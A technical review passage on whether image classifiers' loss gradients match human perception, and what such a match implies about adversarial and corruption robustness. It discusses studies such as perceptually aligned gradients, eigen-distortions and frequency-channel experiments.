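The first four models correlate nearly equally well with ratings, but the detection thresholds separated them clearly. On-Off did best. The four-layer network and the reweighted VGG16 did significantly worse than On-Off, and somewhat worse than the early layers of the original VGG16. All three versions with some gain control, including the one whose correlation with ratings was only 0.74, beat both networks.

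The likely reason is that the ratings cover a fixed set of familiar distortions. A network with more than 400,000 parameters can fit those ratings and still be insensitive to some other pattern that people see at once, and power iteration searches for such patterns. A model with 12 parameters and the structure of early vision is much less likely to fail this way.

The experiment is still a small one, with six photographs and two distortions per model on each, and it tested visibility, not recognition.

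### Distortions that separate models

Two models can share both eigen-distortions but make different predictions for the distortions in between. Suppose models A and B both give haze an eigenvalue of 16 and ripple an eigenvalue of 1, but for a third pattern A has 9 and B has 4. Their eigen-distortions are identical, so an experiment that tests only those can't show which model is better. Testing the third pattern can, because model A predicts that its threshold is 1.33 times that of haze, while model B predicts 2 times.

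A method from 2023 finds such patterns for two models by looking for the changes on which the ratio of their sensitivities is largest and smallest. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, extended it to any number of models. With $d_n(u) = \sqrt{u^{\top}F_n u}$ for the sensitivity of model $n$ to a distortion $u$, they search for the pair $u, v$ that makes the quantity

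$$\log\frac{d_n(u)}{d_n(v)}$$

vary as much as possible from model to model. An experimenter would measure human thresholds for that pair, discard the models that are furthest off, and compute a new pair for the rest. If each round eliminates half of the models, choosing among 64 takes 12 distortions per photograph, compared with 128 eigen-distortions.

Feather and colleagues applied the method to On-Off and its three reduced versions, scaled the two distortions so that a given model was equally sensitive to both, and looked at the results instead of measuring human thresholds. For On-Off, both distortions were visible, which agrees with the 2017 experiment. Both were also visible for the version without any gain control, though the 2017 thresholds had ranked it lowest of the four. The later rounds matter because one pair of distortions tests only one ratio, which a poor model can get right.

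The method also showed that, of two object classifiers tested on 100 photographs, AlexNet was relatively more sensitive to distortions in textured regions and ResNet-50 to distortions in smooth ones. This difference remained after both networks were trained on pictures repainted with misleading textures. But when the comparison included standard and adversarially trained versions of both networks, the distortions separated them by training instead of by architecture. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to unstructured noise, and most layers of the adversarially trained ones to smooth changes in patches of colour or to shading around edges.

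This fits the low-frequency gradient spectra of adversarially trained networks and extends the finding from the loss to internal features. It does not show which kind of network matches human perception better. Feather and colleagues leave open when people are more sensitive to changes in a scene's objects than to changes in its empty parts.

### A distance from a network's own sensitivity

In October 2026, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, used a similar matrix to estimate how different two images look. Their Jacobian Lens Distance relies on a small version of DINOv2, the encoder that learns from unlabelled pictures. DINOv2 cuts an image into patches 14 pixels square and describes each with 384 numbers, which it updates in 12 successive blocks. The method works as follows:

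1. Take the 384 numbers for each patch after the first block, while they still describe local detail.
2. Compute the Jacobian $J$ of the encoder's final summary of the image with respect to those numbers.
3. Average $J^{\top}J$ over patches from 100 ordinary photographs, and keep the 64 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
4. To compare two images, measure how far apart their patches are along those 64 directions only, then add a smaller term for the difference between the final summaries.

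The averaged matrix replaces the separate matrix that eigen-distortions use for each photograph, and this seems to improve predictions of human ratings. On 1,000 pairs of images from one ratings database, the correlation with human scores was 0.861 with the averaged matrix and 0.679 with one computed at each original image. Sensitivity at a single photograph may therefore not reliably predict how people rate visible damage.

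Across four databases, the full distance had an average rank correlation of 0.926 with human ratings, compared with 0.915 for the best hand-designed formula and 0.802 for LPIPS, which its developers fitted to human judgements. Most of the improvement came from the choice of directions. Without the final summary or any colour adjustment, the correlation was 0.905 with the 64 chosen directions and 0.772 with either all 384 or 64 random ones. The researchers used ratings to choose among 245 settings, but not to build the matrix.

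DINOv2's first block predicted best, and accuracy declined in later blocks, as it had in VGG16. But early features predicted poorly until the researchers weighted them by their effect on the final output. The weighting helped in all 14 encoders they tried, though VGG16 gained little, rising from 0.789 to 0.813 on the ratings used for development. DINOv2 reached 0.913 on the same ratings.

The distance can distinguish between corruptions with nearly equal pixel error. In one photograph, heavy JPEG compression and heavy colour noise had almost the same pixel error, but people scored the noisy picture 4.47 and the compressed one 1.66 on a scale up to 9. The distance was four times as large for the compressed picture. The noise changed the patch features considerably, but mostly in directions that hardly affect the encoder's output.

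The researchers also added faint stripes to photographs, as in experiments on contrast sensitivity. Like people, the model was less sensitive in textured areas, and less sensitive to fine diagonal stripes than to horizontal or vertical ones. But its sensitivity to black-and-white stripes peaked at a lower spatial frequency than people's. It was also too sensitive to fine colour patterns, so the researchers blur the colours of both images before comparing them.

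The misplaced peak is a serious flaw when comparing low- and high-frequency corruptions, because the model may exaggerate coarse damage relative to fine damage even though its overall correlation with ratings is high. The distance also correlates poorly with ratings (0.378) for changes in overall contrast, which are the closest thing in that database to one of fog's main effects. This correlation may be low partly because ratings also reflect which picture people prefer.

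Saini and colleagues ran a small test in which ten participants judged 40 trials where different distance measures disagreed. The new distance matched the majority of participants on 24 of the 28 trials where both gave a decisive result. The study did not measure detection thresholds, so nobody has yet tested this distance in the way that the four-layer network was tested in 2017, when it did poorly.

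### When loss falls as damage grows

All of these matrices square the model's response, so they count every change as a positive distance, even though a loss can go down as well as up. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) shows how much the direction of the change matters, using image generators instead of classifiers. These generators learn to remove noise from pictures, and their loss is the error they make in doing so. A high loss means, roughly, that a picture is improbable given what the generator has learned, so one might expect damaged photographs to have a higher loss than clean ones.

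Fukiage tested this with five generators and a standard set of distorted photographs that people had rated. When the distortion was added noise, the loss rose with the damage people reported. For blur, two kinds of JPEG compression and reduced contrast, pictures that looked worse to people tended to have lower loss. These generators predict smooth pictures more accurately, even when distortion made them smooth.

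The reversal seems to depend on whether the corruption adds variation to the picture or removes it. Spatial frequency alone doesn't explain it, because the loss rose even for pink noise, one of the two kinds of noise, which has more power in coarse patterns than in fine ones. The same effect appeared when Fukiage deleted an object's shadow from computer-generated scenes. This made the scenes physically impossible but simpler, and the loss fell in every generator tested.

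The loss did track human judgements when an edit left the picture about as complex as before. In one test, Fukiage turned the eyes and mouth of a face upside down, which looks grotesque in an upright face but is hard to notice when the whole face is inverted. Across 280 pairs of original and edited faces, the median correlation between the rise in loss and the drop in people's naturalness ratings was 0.75 for 25 generators, and the highest was 0.84. For 288 pairs of scenes with swapped shadows, swapped reflections or inconsistent lighting, the median was 0.33 and the highest 0.64. In these scenes, the loss rose little when a reflection was slightly the wrong colour, though people found this very unnatural.

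## Whether human-like gradients show that a model is robust

A classifier is not necessarily robust because its gradient passes one of these tests, for example by being largest on the parts of the dog that people use to recognize it. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarially trained models have gradients that look meaningful, but fragile models might have such gradients too. Inferring robustness from human-like gradients therefore needs separate evidence for each of the two kinds of robustness.

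### Why robust models tend to have meaningful gradients

In 2023 Srinivas and colleagues proposed an explanation that starts from how rare photographs are among all possible images. Random pixel values almost never look like anything. In their explanation, plausible photographs form a manifold, which is a thin, smooth set of points. Some small changes to a photograph, such as a slight turn of a dog's head, produce another plausible photograph, so they are "on-manifold". Most random changes look like grain and lead away from the manifold, so they are "off-manifold".

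A gradient $g$ splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part at right angles to it. The gradient counts as aligned if the off-manifold share of its power is small:

$$\rho = \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

Robustness has a matching definition. Let $f$ be one of the model's outputs, $u$ random Gaussian noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ the off-manifold part of that noise. The model is relatively robust off the manifold if the ratio

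$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}$$

is small. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two ratios are equal when the noise is very faint. The reason is that faint noise changes the output by $\sum_i g_i u_i$, and the average square of this sum is proportional to $\|g\|^2$.

For two neighbouring pixels on the dog's coat, we assume that haze is on-manifold and ripple is off-manifold. A gradient of $(3, 1)$ splits into a haze part $(2, 2)$ with power 8 and a ripple part $(1, -1)$ with power 2, so the off-manifold share is 2/10, or 0.2. If we keep only the ripple part of some faint random noise, the average squared change in the output also falls to a fifth of its value under the full noise.

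The theorem gives two descriptions of the same gradient. It doesn't explain why on-manifold gradients should look meaningful to people, or why robust training should produce them.

For the first point, the researchers consider an ideal classifier that knows exactly how likely each picture is within each class. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid y) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x\mid j)$$

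If dogs and cats appear on lawns equally often, the lawn contributes the same amount to every gradient on the right. Because the probabilities add up to one, these contributions cancel, leaving a gradient only on the animal. The researchers hypothesize that people find a gradient meaningful exactly when it is confined to such informative parts. The argument works only if the background carries no information about the class. A dataset with many varied classes may have no such background, and then even the ideal classifier's gradient could cover the whole picture.

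The second point is puzzling because robust training usually treats all directions alike. One method adds a penalty $\lambda\|g\|^2$ to the training loss. Since the two parts of the gradient are at right angles, the penalty splits into $\lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. Shrinking the on-manifold part makes it harder to tell dogs from cats, but shrinking the off-manifold part doesn't hurt performance on the training photographs, which don't vary in those directions. Training should therefore remove the off-manifold part first. The researchers support this argument with experiments but have no proof for real networks.

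### How excessive robustness spoils the alignment

To test the account, Srinivas and colleagues trained small ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods, each at many strengths. They estimated the on-manifold directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture to 128 numbers and then reconstructs it. As training put more weight on robustness, the networks passed through three regimes:

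| Regime | Response to off-manifold changes | Response to on-manifold changes | Accuracy on clean pictures | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | Moderate | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned | Weak | Moderate | Still fairly high | Highest |
| Excessive | Very weak | Weak | Falls steeply | Falls |

In the excessive regime, the penalty is so strong that it also shrinks the on-manifold part of the gradient. The network then responds too little to changes that would turn a dog into a cat. People do respond to such changes, so the network is less human-like even though it is more robust than a person.

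The alignment scores come from a comparison with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is the generator's cleaned-up version of picture $x$ at noise level $\sigma$, then

$$\frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

approximates the direction in which the picture becomes more probable. The researchers measured how similar the classifier's gradient looked to this direction using LPIPS, the learned estimate of perceptual difference. No people judged the gradients. The researchers also chose the generator's noise level so that the reference direction looked as good as possible.

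Another difficulty is that the main CIFAR-10 comparison used the sum of the raw-score gradients over all classes instead of the loss gradient. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the same gradients, but its weights add up to zero, so anything the classes share cancels. The plain sum measures only this shared part, which has no effect on the loss. A second comparison used the gradient of the predicted class's raw score and gave the same overall pattern. That makes the three regimes more credible, but the second comparison didn't use the loss gradient either.

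A test with handwritten digits does not use the generator. The researchers placed a letter "A" above or below each digit, so they knew which part of the picture was irrelevant. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

Later work also links robustness to recognisable gradients. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that attackers who follow a face classifier's gradients generally recover more recognisable faces from its training data when the classifier is more adversarially robust.

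### Training a model to have aligned gradients

Ganz and colleagues tested the opposite direction in 2023 by training networks to have aligned gradients without any adversarial training. Their reasoning was that people know which changes would turn a dog into a cat and are unaffected by other changes, so a network whose gradients point to the same changes should be hard to fool. They added a second term to the cross-entropy loss:

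$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x z_c,\; t_c(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $t_c(x)$ is a target gradient for class $c$. The cosine is 1 when the raw-score gradient points in the same direction as the target and 0 when the two are at right angles. It does not depend on the size of the gradient.

The target gradients came from four sources. The simplest uses one arbitrary training picture $r_c$ to represent each class and sets $t_c(x) = r_c - x$, the change that would turn the current picture into that one. The second replaces $r_c$ with the average of all training pictures in the class, and the third with the picture from that class that is closest to $x$ in pixel values. The fourth uses a diffusion model that can estimate how probable a picture is with or without a class label:

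$$t_c(x) = \nabla_x\log p(x\mid c) - \nabla_x\log p(x)$$

This is the change that makes the picture more like class $c$ in particular, after subtracting whatever would make it more plausible in general. The generator works on noisy pictures, so the researchers had to choose a noise level. With too little noise, the two terms were almost identical, and with too much, the result was barely related to the picture.

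They attacked the trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One attack limited the root-sum-square change across the whole image to 0.5, and the other limited the change in each pixel value to 8/255.

| Training | Clean pictures | Energy-limited attack | Pixel-limited attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
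| Aligned to one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned to class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned to nearest picture | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned to diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, energy limit | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, pixel limit | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

All four kinds of target made the network much more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 12 to 15 points. At double the energy limit, the network aligned to the diffusion model had 30% accuracy, compared with 19% for the one adversarially trained with an energy limit. With only 5,000 training pictures from another dataset, STL, alignment to the diffusion model gave 66% accuracy under the energy-limited attack, compared with 46% for adversarial training.

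Several controls make it harder to attribute the gain to other causes. The networks never saw altered pictures during training, so they did not learn from attacks. Small gradients can make a network robust, but the extra term rewards the gradients' direction, not their small size. The effect also appeared in other architectures, including vision transformers and VGG networks. Raising $\lambda$ made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust. Adding the term to TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, raised accuracy under the pixel-limited attack from 43.5% to 45.8%.

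This is good evidence that changing a network's gradients can make it robust. It is weaker evidence that their resemblance to human perception is what matters, because none of the targets came from people. Consider the network trained towards one arbitrary picture per class. A class score with exactly the right gradient is

$$z_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-r_c\|^2$$

which rewards pictures for being close to $r_c$ pixel by pixel. Nobody would call that human-like recognition. The gradient of the difference between the "cat" and "dog" scores would be $r_{\text{cat}} - r_{\text{dog}}$, the same for every photograph and mostly coarse, as photographs are. So the benefit might come from having gradients that change little from one picture to the next. Coarseness alone is unlikely to be enough, since the CIFAR-10 network that Huang and colleagues trained on low-pass filtered pictures had almost no accuracy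 under attack.

Another useful control would assign each class a fixed, coarse, meaningless pattern as its target. If that made networks as robust as the cat and dog pictures did, perception would not be needed to explain the robustness. Measuring the size of the trained networks' gradients would also help, since a training term that ignores gradient size can still change it indirectly.

### Recognisable gradients in weakly robust models

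Even if aligned gradients cause some robustness, they may not reveal how much a given network has. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with different limits on how much the training attack could change each pixel value. They then inspected the loss gradients by eye and attacked the networks by following the gradient for ten steps:

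| Limit in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 4/255 | Accuracy under attack, 8/255 | Gradient resembles the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Only a noisy version |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% | Yes |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% | Yes |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% | Yes |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% | Yes |

The network trained with the smallest limit was right less than 5% of the time against the stronger attack, yet its gradients looked aligned. When the researchers changed images far enough along its gradient, a cat turned into something like a dog and a truck into something like a car, as with more robust networks.

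*Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) describes such networks as having "little to no robustness" and concludes that aligned gradients don't guarantee robustness. The conclusion is right, but the description is overstated, because under the weaker attack the same network was right 34% of the time and the standard network almost never was. A viewer who sees a recognisable gradient can reasonably guess that the network is not a standard one, but can't tell whether its accuracy under attack is 5% or 47%.

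The 2020 results also fit the idea that moderate robustness gives the most useful gradients. Aggarwal and colleagues used each network's heat map to estimate a box around the bird in a photograph. They counted the box as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. The standard network succeeded on 60% of photographs. Training with the smallest adversarial changes raised this to 78%, but training with changes four times as large raised it to only 70%. The study tested too few networks to show what level of robustness is best, and its test measures how well the heat maps locate the bird, not whether they highlight the features people use.

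### Testing whether the human channel causes robustness

In May 2026, Shao and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 for the human channel in their brain-guided networks, the strongest numerical link between robustness and human frequency sensitivity. But those networks had learned from different brain areas, ranging from early visual cortex to areas that respond to whole objects, and the networks that learned from later areas tended to be more robust. Anything else that changes steadily along that sequence would also correlate with robustness, whether or not it makes networks more robust.

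To change the frequency bias directly, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes and replaced 30% or 50% of the training pictures with phase-scrambled versions. These versions left only one frequency band intact, so that band was the most reliable source of information about the object. The researchers then attacked each network at seven strengths and summarised its accuracy as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength. Each result came from five networks with different random starting weights.

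| Band left intact in training | Adversarial robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Clearly lower, and lower still with more scrambled pictures |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image | About the same or slightly higher |
| Broader low-frequency range, reaching into the human channel | About the same or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some pictures, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |

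The training shifted the networks' sensitivity towards the chosen bands. The networks biased towards low frequencies shifted much more than the brain-guided ones but gained less robustness. If the shift were the main cause of the robustness, a larger shift should have produced at least as large a gain.

Shao and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, scrambling one band and leaving the rest intact. Scrambling the human channel made networks less robust, but scrambling the lowest frequencies reduced robustness more. The human channel therefore seems to contain some information that helps networks resist attacks, but not to be especially important.

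The researchers conclude that the frequency shift is a by-product of learning to organise images in a more brain-like way. To check this, they compared how networks and one person's brain grouped the same 1,000 pictures. The frequency-biased networks matched the brain no better than ordinary ones did, apart from small gains in early and middle visual areas for one version with a strong low-frequency bias. The brain-guided networks matched it much more closely.

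This experiment is better evidence about cause than the correlation, but it has limits. Training on scrambled pictures may change more than which band a network prefers. The robustness score counts all test pictures, so part of the drop could reflect lower accuracy on clean photographs. A brain's frequency preferences may also come from its wiring, which changing the training pictures can't imitate. And the experiment measured how attack power was spread over frequencies, which differs from the width of the band in which noise does harm. It therefore doesn't fully rule out the 2023 suggestion that networks with a narrower channel would be more robust.

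### More human-like behaviour from a simple blur

Wolff and colleagues showed in February 2026 that a model's behaviour can become more human-like without further training. They blurred the input to a large CLIP model, which brought its errors closer to people's. The blur also changed how the model classified pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among decisions that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape rose from 60% to 96%, the same as for people.

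Other researchers found similar behaviour in Imagen, an image generator that can also classify pictures, and suggested that learning to generate images was the reason. But Imagen shrinks its input to 64 pixels square, which removes fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues shrank CLIP's input to the same size, CLIP's agreement with people was higher than Imagen's. They also used an algorithm to find the filter that gave the best agreement, and that filter mainly kept low frequencies.

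The blur changes the gradient too, although the researchers did not compute it. If $B$ is the blur and the model receives $Bx$ instead of $x$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L(Bx) = B^{\top}\,\nabla L\big|_{Bx}$$

so the gradient for the original picture passes through the same blur and loses its fine detail. The best Gaussian blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. It multiplies a wave of $f$ cycles per pixel by $e^{-2\pi^2(2.5)^2f^2}$. On a picture 224 pixels wide, that leaves about 15% of the amplitude at 28 cycles per image and less than 0.1% at 56.

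Those are the edges of the human channel. A filter that makes the model's errors more like people's therefore removes most of the band where noise disrupts people most. But people in the blur experiment saw the pictures only briefly, while people in the masking experiment had no time limit. A gradient spectrum can match human perception under brief viewing but not under unlimited viewing, so a claim that it is human-like should state the viewing conditions.

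The blurred model's lower-frequency gradient and more human-like errors also don't show that it is harder to attack, which Wolff and colleagues didn't test. Shao and colleagues mention earlier work in which a built-in blur improved adversarial robustness, but warn that such a filter also alters the gradients that attacks follow. The attacks might then fail because those gradients are less useful, even if the model is no more robust.

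### Robust models still disagree with people about categories

If robustness made models see as people do, the most robust classifiers should also sort ambiguous pictures into the same categories as people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (November 2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. For each pair of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, they searched for pictures that the two would confidently assign to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". An image generator produced the candidates, so the results contained object-like forms instead of plain noise. Sixty people then each chose between the two classes for a share of the 1,008 pictures, with ten judgements per picture.

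Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 49% to 51% of the pictures designed to split it from another classifier. The average over all four had to be about 50%, however well they matched people, because the two classifiers gave opposite answers on every such picture and each human response matched exactly one of them. But none of the four stood out, whereas in a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier reached 86% to 88%.

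The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with an individual participant on 67.3% of judgements, while two participants agreed with each other on 81.3%. Guessing would give 50%. The best of the 17 reached 73.2%. Among these classifiers, higher accuracy under attack was not associated with more agreement with people.

The pictures were chosen to make robust classifiers disagree, not people, which probably widens the gap between classifiers and people compared with ordinary photographs. All 17 classifiers were near the top of a robustness leaderboard, so comparing them shows little about how robust models differ from standard ones. In earlier work with small pictures, which Reznik and colleagues cite, people tended to agree with the robust model when it disagreed with a standard one. Adversarial training may therefore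 bring a model closer to people but still leave it agreeing with them much less often than they agree with each other.

Although the researchers did not examine gradients, the result shows why a human-like gradient near a photograph is little evidence of how the model classifies pictures further away. Adversarial training keeps a model's answer stable within a small distance of each training picture. It does not directly teach the model where "lion" should end and "race car" begin outside those regions.

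### How many images a model accepts as a cat

A geometric account from March 2026 concerns those outer regions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* considers all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, the researchers started with random pixels and followed the gradient that raised the probability of, say, "cat" until it passed 90%. They then measured in how many directions the samples varied, using the participation ratio:

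$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions. $d$ ranges from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to the total number of directions, when the variance is equal along all of them. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 directions. $d$ was about 3,060 for a standard network and about 10 for real photographs of one class.

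A simple model shows why this could make a network easy to attack. If two pixel values are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average of their squared difference is $1/6$. Two random pictures with 3,072 values are therefore at a squared distance of about 512. If a set of pictures extends freely in $d$ directions, a random picture only has to move in the remaining ones to reach it, so the squared distance is roughly

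$$\frac{3072-d}{6}$$

plus a correction because the set has a limited size. For a set with few dimensions the distance is about 500, and for one that extends in every direction it falls to about 50. A dog photograph would then have a "cat" image close by, whatever the dog looks like.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional sets, as the account predicts, though the most robust networks' sets still had a dimension of around 250. Some of their lowest-dimensional classes gave samples recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer. A network with 43% accuracy under attack gave only noise-like samples, even though much less robust networks had passed Aggarwal and colleagues' visual test in 2020. That test started from photographs, which already contain an object. Starting from random pixels is stricter because the gradient has to produce the whole object.

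Two features of the method make these numbers less striking. First, sampling starts from random noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If that takes only a few small steps, the samples are still mostly noise and vary in nearly all directions. High dimension and short distance then partly measure the same thing, so their correlation is not strong independent support for the theory. Second, the comparison uses real photographs to represent human perception, but people accept many other images as cats. They would still see a cat in a photo with faint grain added in any of the 3,072 directions. People and the network do differ, since people don't see cats in random noise, but the gap between 10 and 3,060 doesn't measure by how much.

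### What a match implies about adversarial robustness

A gradient that people find meaningful is reasonable evidence that a classifier has some adversarial robustness, but poor evidence of how much. Standard networks in the 2018 and 2020 experiments had noisy gradients and almost no accuracy under attack, and Ganz and colleagues showed that changing the gradient can itself make a network more robust. A poor match with human perception could mean, by Srinivas and colleagues' account, that the network is too fragile or that it is too insensitive to everything. Accuracy on clean pictures would help to distinguish the two, because only the overly insensitive network should lose much of it.

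A match in spatial frequency is much weaker evidence that a model is robust. The experiment that pushed networks towards the human frequency channel made them easier to attack, so there is little reason to treat a peak between 28 and 56 cycles per image as a sign of safety or to create one as a defence.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Most of the experiments that changed gradients or frequency biases used small networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on 50 ImageNet classes, so they don't show whether aligned gradients predict robustness in current models trained on huge web image collections. None of the experiments trained networks to match gradients derived from human detection or recognition thresholds and then attacked those networks, which would most directly test whether human-like gradients indicate robustness.

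### What a match implies about corruption robustness

Even in theory, the property that supposedly makes gradients meaningful may protect a network from noise but not from fog. If a gradient lies entirely on the manifold, faint off-manifold grain doesn't change the output, to a first approximation. But foggy photographs are real photographs, so a change from clear to foggy weather may lie largely on the manifold, where the network remains sensitive. How far this holds depends on the training data, since a collection without foggy pictures would have a different manifold.

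This fits how accurate adversarially trained networks were in fog and under noise in earlier experiments. It also fits the fact that only one of the two networks with low-frequency gradients failed badly in fog.

The closest direct evidence is a small test by Ganz and colleagues. They compared the CIFAR-10 network aligned to a diffusion model with one adversarially trained under an energy limit, using attacks that search for a damaging amount of an ordinary corruption:

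| Corruption used by the attack | Adversarially trained | Aligned to diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast reduction | 20.0% | 44.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 28.0% | 51.5% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 29.9% | 42.6% |
| Blended uniform noise | 35.0% | 34.3% |

The large difference under contrast reduction is encouraging, because contrast loss is a main effect of fog. But people would call both networks' gradients meaningful, so having such gradients can't by itself explain the difference. The comparison also leaves out a standard network, which might have done better than either. Accuracy under an attack that picks the corruption's strength for each picture is closer to worst-case accuracy than to average accuracy in bad weather.

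Aggarwal and colleagues examined a different kind of change by training networks on photographs of house numbers and testing them on handwritten digits. Weak adversarial training raised accuracy from 54% to 76%. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the training pictures instead raised it to 75%, so the benefit didn't depend on adversarial training. Without a measure of gradient alignment for both kinds of network, we can't tell whether alignment played any part.

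The blurred CLIP model is a counterexample to the simplest form of the claim, because its errors became more like people's while its accuracy on altered pictures fell. Current models can beat people on some corruptions, and making such a model more human-like may mean losing information it was using well.

Shao and colleagues tested only adversarial attacks, and Reznik and colleagues used no common corruptions. A proper test would need many networks with different degrees of alignment, measured against people who saw the same foggy and noisy pictures. Researchers could then check whether alignment predicts accuracy under new corruptions better than accuracy on clean images and a few ordinary corruption tests do. Without that result, an engineer choosing a classifier for a camera that must work in fog should test the candidates on foggy photographs.

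## What a gradient map cannot tell about a model's behaviour

A loss gradient describes exactly how a model's loss responds to changes in one image, but only changes too small to see. People use gradient maps to support much broader claims, such as that a model will stay accurate in thick fog, resist attacks or recognize dogs by their faces. Any of these claims can be false even if the gradient is correct, so each needs its own test.

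### Large corruptions

Suppose a model has two classes, "dog" and "cat", and its score for "dog" exceeds its score for "cat" by a margin $m$. The cross-entropy loss for a picture of a dog is then

$$L = \log(1+e^{-m})$$

On the clear photograph the margin is 4, so the model gives "dog" a probability of 98%. Fog lowers the margin by 1 per unit of severity. At the clear photograph the loss rises by $1/(1+e^4)$, or about 0.018, per unit, and the gradient predicts that it will keep rising at that rate:

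| Severity | Margin | Predicted rise in loss | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.11 | 2.11 |

At severity 4, the model can no longer distinguish a dog from a cat, and the loss has risen more than nine times as much as the gradient predicted. The margin between the two scores falls linearly with severity, so the whole error comes from the formula that turns scores into a loss, which is almost flat while the model is confident and gets steeper as confidence drops.

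The same effect can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A has a margin of 8 that fog lowers by 3 per unit of severity, and model B has a margin of 2 that fog lowers by 0.5 per unit. On the clear photograph, B's loss rises about 60 times as fast as A's. But at severity 3, A's margin is −1 and it outputs "cat", while B's is 0.5 and it still outputs "dog".

Researchers can check for this error by computing the loss at every severity and plotting it against the gradient's prediction. To get the prediction, they multiply each pixel's change by its gradient entry at the clear photograph and add up the results.

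Plotting the margin against a prediction from its own gradient also helps. If only the loss departs from its prediction, the cause is the flat part of the loss formula. If the margin does too, the network itself is responding differently as the fog thickens. With random noise, each point should be an average over several samples.

At very low severities the measured and predicted curves should agree, and if they don't, the computed gradient may be wrong. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence against adversarial attacks, includes such a check for a vision transformer. For ten random directions $v$ per image, it compares the gradient's slope with the measured slope

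$$\frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}$$

for step sizes $\eta$ of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The typical mismatch was between 0.001 and 0.01, which sounds small. But the median gradient had a length of 1.67, and on a picture with 150,528 pixel values, a gradient of that length has a slope of only about 0.004 in a typical random direction. If the reported mismatches are absolute differences, they could be as large as the slopes themselves. A better check would use the direction in which the corruption changes the picture, and report the mismatch as a share of the predicted slope.

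### Same answers, different gradients

Two networks can give nearly the same answers on every test photograph and still have different gradients, because a gradient also depends on how a network responds to images right beside the photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret's argument from 2020 is an extreme case: adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score changes the raw-score gradients but not the loss gradient. In the loss gradient the extra terms cancel, because the probabilities $p_c$ and the targets $t_c$ each sum to 1:

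$$\sum_c (p_c-t_c)\,(\nabla_x z_c+\nabla_x g) = \nabla_x L + \Big(\sum_c p_c-\sum_c t_c\Big)\nabla_x g = \nabla_x L$$

Someone could therefore add any pattern to a raw-score map without changing the model's answers.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an alteration to VGG19, an ImageNet classifier, that strongly distorted heatmaps based on raw scores but did not change those based on probabilities. A second map, drawn from the loss or the probability, can reveal such a distortion. If the two maps look very different, much of the raw-score map shows something that all the classes share.

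The loss gradient has a different weakness, which Srinivas and Fleuret describe in an appendix. Adding a ripple $\epsilon\sin(kx)$ to the loss, where $x$ is one pixel's brightness, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $k = 10{,}000$, changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change the pixel's gradient entry by as much as 10. The ripple repeats about every 0.0006 units of brightness, while neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit picture are about 0.004 apart, so the gradient would be a poor guide to any change that the picture file could store.

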